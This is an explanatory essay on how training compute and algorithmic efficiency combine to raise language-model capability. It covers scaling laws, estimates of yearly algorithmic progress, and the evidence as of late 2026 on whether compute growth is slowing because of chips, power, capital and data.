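# Algorithmic advances that could restore rapid growth in AI capability after scaling slows

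## How compute and algorithms combine to raise AI capability

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have become much more capable since about 2020. A large part of the improvement came from developers using ever more computation for training. Better algorithms and training data also helped by letting developers get more out of the same computation. If growth in computation slows, better algorithms might keep capability rising at its recent pace, or restore that pace after a dip. A lasting slowdown is still hypothetical, since capability indices were still rising fast in the summer of 2026.

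A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the correct next token. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this requires, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers usually approximate it as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because each parameter requires about two operations per token for the prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

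### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly, following a power law, as parameters, data or compute grow. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, gives their exponent for compute as about 0.050. With that exponent, doubling the compute lowers the error by a little over 3 percent, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute.

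The version that most later work builds on comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, the average penalty for failing to predict the next token. A loss of 1.97, for instance, means the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 14 percent. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

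The constants in the original paper were slightly off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points read off one of the paper's figures, and traced the errors to rounding and to an optimiser that had stopped too early. Their refitted formula is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. The table applies it to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and to two hypothetical models, each with ten times the parameters and training text of the one before.

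| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Error above the floor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.030 | 1.848 |

Each row uses a hundred times the compute of the row above it. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.088 and the next by only 0.039, but each removes about 56 percent of the loss remaining above the floor. Halving that remaining loss takes roughly fifty times the compute, whatever the starting point. Developers who wanted steady improvement therefore had to keep multiplying their compute, since adding a fixed amount each year would soon have reduced the loss very little.

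The formula fits the data well, but it is not a law of nature. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in their data, so extrapolating from very small models gives different predictions than extrapolating from larger ones. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative on other collections of training runs. On one collection, the alternative's error in extrapolating to larger models is about a third of the Chinchilla formula's (0.47 against 1.48), but the two errors are almost equal for the farthest extrapolations. The exact losses in the lower rows of the table are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

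### Counting better algorithms as extra compute

Chinchilla also shows that models can improve without more compute. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text, and beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. In the corrected formula, the data term accounts for 0.132 of Gopher's 0.182 error above the floor, which means the model was far too big for the amount of text it was trained on. A well-balanced model would have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

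Researchers describe such savings as gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that less training compute is needed to reach a fixed capability. The term here includes gains from better data. A researcher writing in the newsletter of Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, prefers "software progress" for algorithmic and data gains together, because filtering the training text cuts the compute needed for a given capability just as a better architecture does. The researcher suspects that data accounts for most of the gain.

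Researchers measure a single improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to estimate it. Researchers train two models with the same compute C, one in the old way and one with the new method added, and compare their scores. They then estimate C′, the compute that the old way would have needed to reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C, so if the old way would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

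A compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on the benchmark, and also on the model's family and size, so a figure given without a benchmark and scale is close to meaningless. For the training method behind InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues found a gain of over 3,900 on instruction following, over 130 on some other language benchmarks, and none on many more. Asking a model to reason step by step typically helps larger models more.

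Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year. If efficiency has tripled since that year, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁵. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) replaced the number of parameters (N) and the amount of data (D) in the scaling law with "effective" values that grow exponentially over time even when the real quantities stay fixed. They fitted this law to models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, though such estimates vary widely.

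On a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, a better algorithm in the simple case shifts the whole curve to the left. Every level of capability then requires, say, a third as much compute as before. But an algorithm can also make the curve steeper. The efficiency gain then varies with the amount of compute, so no single multiplier describes it. The post in Epoch AI's newsletter describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's efficiency gain was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, both tiny amounts of compute by current standards.

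Ho and colleagues could not determine which account fits the historical record. Versions of their model in which the exponents differ or change over time predicted held-out data about as well as the version with a plain shift.

### The two curves that forecasters watch

Loss is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, a caveat that also appears in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Forecasters therefore follow measures of how well models perform tasks.

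The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale because single benchmarks, by Epoch AI's account, tend to saturate within one to three years. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's current version estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together from scores alone, with no assumptions about compute or release dates. A model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models and changes in slope are meaningful. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, faster than before. The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks, including that some developers optimise for them.

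The other measure is the time horizon, which is estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time (or 80 percent of the time, in a stricter version). A horizon of one hour means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, regardless of how long the model itself takes. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months.

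When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

### What "scaling slows" can mean

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie these quantities together. Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute and A algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that the horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C. Then

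$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = \frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log C}\left(\frac{d\log C}{dt} + \frac{d\log A}{dt}\right)$$

The horizon's growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of compute and efficiency, multiplied by a factor for how strongly the horizon responds to extra compute. People who say that scaling is slowing can mean different parts of this calculation.

People who say scaling is slowing may mean that compute is growing more slowly. In this case, each doubling of compute still brings the same benefit, but developers wait longer for the next one. Whitfill and colleagues study this kind of slowdown.

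People who say scaling is slowing may instead mean that each doubling of compute now adds less capability. The evidence for this would be a capability curve that flattens when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Shrinking drops in loss are not evidence, because the scaling law predicts them. Whitfill and colleagues looked for such flattening in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. They estimated most of the models' time horizons from other benchmarks, so the test is rough. The time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top.

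Part of that levelling off may be due to a shortage of data. Meta trained its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models on the same body of text, so the largest had no more training data than the smallest. After Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the straight line fitted better.

A shortage of usable data is a separate problem from a shortage of compute. If the training text stays at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula predicts that the loss will never fall below 1.892, no matter how many parameters the model has. With enough new text, a model that balanced parameters and data would pass that level at about sixty times Chinchilla's compute. Developers can train a model on the same text again, but the benefit of repetition falls off quickly. Algorithms that only reduce the amount of arithmetic do little to relieve a data shortage, so developers would need ones that learn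 more from each token.

### How large an advance would have to be

Some illustrative numbers give a sense of the task. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. Now let compute growth drop to 1.5-fold:

| | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 5× | 3× | 15× |
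| After, efficiency unchanged | 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× |
| After, old pace restored | 1.5× | 10× | 15× |

Capability has tended to follow the logarithm of effective compute, so a fall in the annual growth of effective compute from 15-fold to 4.5-fold would slow progress only to about 56 percent of its old speed. What used to take a year would take about 22 months. Closing the gap entirely would still be hard, because efficiency would have to improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which is slightly more than twice as fast on the logarithmic scale.

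Whether an advance closes the gap permanently depends on whether it changes the slope of the curve or only lifts the curve once. The smaller innovations in the comparison of transformers with LSTMs seem to have been one-off lifts, and they contributed very little overall. The rebalancing of model size and data that produced Chinchilla contributed more. Ho and colleagues estimate that it gave a two- to fourfold compute saving for the largest models of the time, and because the saving depended on scale, it also changed the slope. In the example above, the yearly shortfall is a factor of 3.3, so a one-off fourfold jump would cover about 14 months of it. Even a hundredfold jump would cover less than four years, after which capability would be higher than without the jump but would again grow at the slower rate.

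A higher yearly rate of efficiency gain, by contrast, speeds up capability growth for as long as the higher rate lasts. Sustaining it requires a continuing supply of improvements, each building on the ones before, rather than a single discovery, however good.

An advance can also make the curve steeper, so that each increase in compute adds more capability. In the example, each tenfold increase in effective compute would have to add 1.8 times as much capability as before. If compute stopped growing, developers would get the new method's gain at the current scale but no further gain from the steeper slope.

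Between the two measurements, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. This relation may well not hold at larger scales. If it did, fivefold yearly growth in compute would roughly double measured efficiency each year without any new inventions, while 1.5-fold growth would raise it only about 1.2-fold. To the extent that the threefold yearly gain in the example came from this effect, it would shrink as compute growth slowed, and 4.5-fold would be too optimistic.

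## Why compute scaling is expected to slow, and whether it has

The fivefold yearly growth in the example above is close to the real trend. In *Trends in AI* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this, since computing performance per dollar has recently risen about 1.5-fold a year. Developers got the rest by buying many more chips and running them for longer, both of which become harder as the amounts grow.

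### Longer construction times

A developer could in principle order a thousand times more compute at once. Investors are unlikely to pay for that, because nobody knows what the resulting models would earn. They would rather pay for a smaller increase, watch how the products sell and then decide on the next one. Each round therefore lasts at least as long as the lead time, meaning the time from planning a model to deploying it. Epoch AI argues that lead times lengthen as investments grow, because larger orders depend on slower parts of the supply chain:

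| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

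In Epoch AI's estimate, lead times grow by four to five years as investment rises about ten-thousandfold, or roughly a year for every tenfold increase. At the time of the estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Longer lead times would push the date to around 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5-fold a year.

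A year per tenfold increase is a best guess, and Epoch AI also considers four months plausible. Some projects have gone much faster than the table suggests. xAI, for instance, built its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days. Better benchmarks might also let investors judge a model's earning power without waiting for sales. Finally, the argument concerns a company's total compute, so a developer could keep enlarging its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a bigger share.

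### How long a training run is worth running

A developer that starts a long training run commits early to the chips and algorithms of the day, while a rival that starts later can use better ones. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year, and that the run must finish by a fixed date. A run of T years has to start T years before that date, so its effective compute is proportional to

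$$T\,e^{-gT}$$

This is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI uses median estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and the price-performance of chips improves 1.35-fold. These give g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's own calculation gives the same median, with a confidence interval of 6 to 14 months.

The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, based on 38 models released since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If run length stopped growing and other trends continued, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

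The limit on run length also depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the rate needed to restore the old pace in the earlier example, the optimal run would last only about 4.6 months. Faster algorithmic progress would therefore reduce the compute used in each run by roughly half, but this would be a one-time reduction.

### Chips, power and money

The leading developers have been able to expand their compute faster than the chip industry has grown because they started with a small share of the world's chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If the two companies start from 20 percent and both grow at OpenAI's rate,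 their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only slightly faster than the industry. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

Chip supply also limits scaling. Much of the early growth in AI chip supply came from factories that switched from other products, such as graphics chips for games, and this works only until AI takes most of the output. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), published in the newsletter Second Thoughts, cites a forecast that AI would use more than half of the world's memory-chip production in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. It also describes a common expectation that AI will take up most advanced chip manufacturing by 2030. After that, supply could grow only as fast as companies build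 and improve factories.

Electric power mainly affects how quickly developers can build data centers. The largest sites now have about a gigawatt of capacity. Using satellite images and permits, Epoch AI finds that construction on that scale takes about two years from the first land clearing. Sites that already have a large power connection are scarce, which is one reason Anthropic's buildout uses several property developers at once.

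Capital could run short too. As of June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Companies in that position have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to expand further.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind chips and data centres for Anthropic, under a plan that the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Anthropic's partners arranged much of the debt before its revenue took off, which counts against the idea that investors wait to see returns. But suppliers took on part of the risk. Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, backed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion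 chip loan. Investors who lent the other $4.5 billion without that backing, and who are repaid last, receive 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the backed debt. Lenders are also releasing the money in about 16 stages as the equipment is installed. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

### The stock of human text

Developers could also run out of human-written text for pre-training. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast when this would happen. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, Epoch AI estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers will use them up between 2026 and 2032.

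A rough calculation gives a date within that range. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained once on all 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and need about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 50 times the compute used for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, developers would reach that level around the start of 2028. They would use all the text sooner if they trained smaller models on more text, and later if they spent much of the compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks.

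Model-written text is the obvious substitute, but it had not replaced human text in pre-training by the time of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. According to *AI Summer, Data Winter*, Data Stewards' commentary on that report, mixing the two can speed up training without beating high-quality human text.

### Who expects a slowdown, and when

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in the growth of AI capability, perhaps after a slight slowdown in 2026. His reasons include the limited room left for easy gains from reinforcement learning. He thinks scaling may matter about half as much as it did before, but he says new research or a batch of new compute could complicate this forecast.

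A panel of experts reached a similar view in November 2026 for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which assesses the field every five years. According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years. It now thinks that good new data is running short and that computing for the most advanced models costs too much. It expects further progress to come more from better algorithms, from models of modest size and from letting them reason for longer. The panel also notes a growing backlash against data centres in the United States. Constantin adds that voters there had just rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

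Earlier in 2026, Stanford HAI wrote in its AI Index that AI capability "is not plateauing" and is accelerating. Both assessments can be right, since capability can keep rising for some time on compute that developers have already bought.

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, compute for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits in energy, chips or data. It is less certain that companies will keep paying for this growth, because disappointing revenue could lead to sharp cuts in investment. The report did not predict a slowdown before 2030, and considered everything from a stall to a dramatic acceleration plausible by then.

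### Growth in late 2026

Spending had not slowed by the autumn of 2026. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) put the year's AI capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, although some of that pays for power contracts, leases and the upkeep of existing systems. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Publications* list puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. The lead-time forecast started from 2.2-fold growth at OpenAI and predicted that growth would decline, so it has been wrong about spending so far.

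The evidence from chip sales is more mixed. The total computing power of chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT set off a surge in demand, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth shows no clear sign of slowing further. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit.

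Data centres have grown quickly too. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing capacity, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

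That pace may soon slow. Epoch AI projects no new record until October 2027, and then 3.7 million H100 equivalents at Meta's Hyperion site in January 2028. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would be about 5 million by then. The shortfall is modest, and Epoch AI's list of planned sites is incomplete. OpenAI's plans also suggest a mild slowdown: if its forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 means 12, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

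Training compute itself is much harder to track. The fivefold trend is an average since 2020, and Epoch AI said in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed models from after early 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes, parameter counts or training duration for several of their most compute-intensive systems. Even the total compute available to a developer can be unclear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025.

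If the trend has continued since Grok 4, the largest training run of November 2026 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Enough hardware exists for a run of that size, since 1.5 million H100 equivalents at 30 percent of their peak speed could complete it in about 100 days. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether a company has carried out such a run.

### Why GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute

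OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but did better on many tasks, including coding and search. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI attributes this to a shift towards post-training, the stage that refines a model after pre-training.

Developers used to use about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made post-training far more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer using these methods could reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, it could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training.

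OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI believes this would have taken more experiments, training data and time than OpenAI could manage while rivals such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model.

GPT-5 shows that better methods can outweigh using less compute in the final training run. That comparison leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI needed less compute overall. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which covers both final training runs and experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

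The saving may also be hard to repeat. Post-training started at about 1 percent of the compute for pre-training, so developers could multiply it at little cost. By one estimate, it grows tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would catch up with pre-training in eight months. After that, each further increase would be expensive. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models but disclosed so little that the prediction is difficult to check.

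GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. At that rate, compute grew at most about 1.6-fold a year, close to the slow rate in the earlier example, while the largest runs of any kind kept growing fivefold a year. Some of those large runs produced unremarkable models. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

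The ECI began to rise faster during a period when the compute used in the best models' final training runs was growing slowly. This gives some support to the idea that algorithms can make up for slower growth in compute. But developers were also spending much more on experiments, which a general shortage of compute would limit.

### The position in late November 2026

There is good evidence that compute growth will slow from 2027 onward, but total spending and chip sales since 2024 show little sign of a slowdown yet. The clearest sign is the 2023–2025 lull in the growth of compute used for the best models' final training runs, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it has ended.

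The evidence is weaker that each doubling of compute now adds less capability. The ECI has kept rising at its faster pace. Testing the claim properly would require knowing how much compute recent models were trained with. Grok 4's results fit the claim, but weaker algorithms at xAI would explain them equally well.

New human text may plausibly be running short already. The AI100 panel believes the shortage has begun, and in the 2024 forecast the supply could run out as early as 2026. The leading companies keep the size of their datasets secret, so there is no direct evidence that a shortage has held back any particular model.

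## How fast algorithmic efficiency has improved

Whether better algorithms can make up for slower growth in compute depends partly on how fast algorithms are already improving. The worked example at the start assumed a threefold efficiency gain each year, roughly what researchers estimated for the years up to 2023. Later estimates go as high as 60-fold a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led two of the main studies, now guesses 10-fold a year.

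Almost all of these figures come from records of existing models rather than experiments. For each model, researchers need an estimate of its training compute, a measure of its capability and a release date. They can turn those records into a yearly rate in two ways.

### Following the cheapest model at each level

One method is to fix a level of capability and track the least training compute that anyone has needed to reach it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used it to check the main result of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that set out the method behind the ECI. They took bands of the capability scale 0.3 units wide; for comparison, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is a little under 0.6 units. In each band, they found the first model with known training compute, then every later model that used less compute than any before it. Where a band had enough such models, they fitted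 a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute.

Yearly reductions across the ten bands ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The result depends heavily on where the band lies. The band of models scoring between 1.3 and 1.6 gave a 300-fold yearly reduction, but moving it up by 0.1 cut that to 10-fold. Ho and his co-authors consider the method quite unreliable and put it in an appendix.

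Aaron Scher relied more heavily on the same approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). He used models from 2023 to 2025, with Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a benchmark average. The median efficiency gain across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his judgement of each level was about 60-fold. One level implied 30,000-fold a year, which Epoch AI treats as an obvious outlier. Scher expected a gain of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

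Even with good data, estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the performance level at which models are compared. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which deals with image recognition, found that this choice can change the estimate about tenfold. Early models could reach an easy level with somewhat more compute, so better algorithms seem to have saved little. They might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard level, in which case nearly all the improvement is attributed to algorithms.

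### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 and its small open model gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute, but that gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. GPT-3 dates from mid-2020. Gpt-oss-20b came out in August 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-20b* page.

GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters for every token. The newer model has 20.9 billion, by OpenAI's count, and uses only 3.6 billion per token. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters used per token and D is the number of training tokens, so the same amount of compute trained the newer model on roughly 49 times as many tokens.

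To get a rate, Anson Ho looked at how MMLU scores rose with pre-training compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. That relationship indicates how much compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. Dividing this by the compute actually used gives the total gain, G. The models are about 5.2 years apart, so

$$\text{yearly gain} = G^{1/5.2}$$

Ho estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 2-fold to 5-fold a year, for a total gain of between 37-fold and 4,300-fold. Even for two models with matching compute, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 100.

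The test is probably part of the problem, because a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in compute near a benchmark's ceiling. Epoch AI notes that most benchmarks on which GPT-3 scored appreciably were close to their ceiling before GPT-5 appeared, and OpenAI's o3 had already reached 93 percent on MMLU. The comparison also leaves out inference compute, and unlike GPT-3, gpt-oss-20b reasons at length before it answers.

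### Fitting a formula to many models

The other method avoids choosing a capability level. Researchers use data from many models to fit a formula that relates capability to compute and release date, then calculate the yearly gain from the fitted constants. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that this in effect averages over all levels. But the method needs a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

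The threefold figure comes from the 2024 fit by Ho and colleagues, in which effective parameters and effective data grow over time. They used 231 models and measured how well each predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. Because compute is proportional to parameters times data, the two growth rates add up:

$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

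Here T_N and T_D are the times better algorithms take to double the effective parameters and the effective data, and T_C is the doubling time for effective compute. Their preferred version gave a T_C of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Epoch AI reported a later calculation with updated data, which gave a similar central figure of about 3-fold per year but a much wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

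The 2025 paper used capability scores instead of text prediction. With S for a model's score and C for its training compute, Ho and colleagues assumed that

$$S = k \ln C + b$$

The constant k is how much the score rises with compute when the algorithms stay the same, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k within three families of Meta's models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), so that the training recipe stayed the same. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they worked out b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore

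$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The table sets these figures beside the one from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and Anson Ho's overall judgement of February 2026.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, fitted formula | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× (across Llama families) |
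| Ho and colleagues, 2025, fixed capability | Mostly pre-training | 10× | 2–400× (range of bands) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2–40× (95% interval) |
| Scher, 2025 | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (80% interval around a forecast of 20×) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80% interval) |

Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says his best guess might change from day to day. He still thinks efficiency probably improves several-fold each year, because the results of different approaches are all consistent with that. Their agreement is some evidence, but less than the number of rows in the table suggests, because the studies use overlapping data and share several weaknesses.

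### Why the estimates differ

The 6-fold figure depends on only twelve Llama models, four in each family, and small errors in k have large effects because k is in the exponent. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20 implies a 4.5-fold gain and a k of 0.12 implies a 12-fold gain. The estimated yearly gain was 4-fold using only the Llama 2 models and 20-fold using only the Llama 3.1 models. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result and could not explain why it was so different, but they had no strong reason to drop it.

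Newer models have also tended to use more compute, so it is hard to tell which of the two made a model better. The same researchers estimated k within families to avoid this problem. When they instead put date and compute into a single regression, they estimated a gain of 20-fold a year. Their estimate fell to about 3-fold a year when they calculated k from all models together and ignored date, because this credited some of the algorithmic progress to compute.

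#### Better and worse laboratories

Parker Whitfill raised a further problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The 2024 study treats algorithmic quality as a function of the date alone, as if every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. But some are ahead, and a laboratory that knows how good its methods are will consider that when deciding how much compute and data to use.

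This can bias the estimate in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a laboratory with better methods may need less data to stay ahead, while a weaker rival compensates by using more. The fit then underestimates the benefit of data and overestimates algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations with a true gain of 45 percent a year, a moderate positive correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data produced an estimate of 16.5 percent, and a moderate negative correlation produced an estimate of 93 percent.

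Whitfill suspects that the 2024 figure is too high. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give an exponent for data of about 0.37, while the historical fit gave about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap would mean that the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. If that correction applied to the whole threefold gain, efficiency would have grown only about 13 percent a year. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

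#### Compute that nobody counted

Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, makes the small model look very efficient because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the compute. Training on text written by other models raises the same problem. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis, and including them only changed the estimate from 6-fold to 5-fold. That is mildly reassuring, although developers often don't disclose whether a model is distilled.

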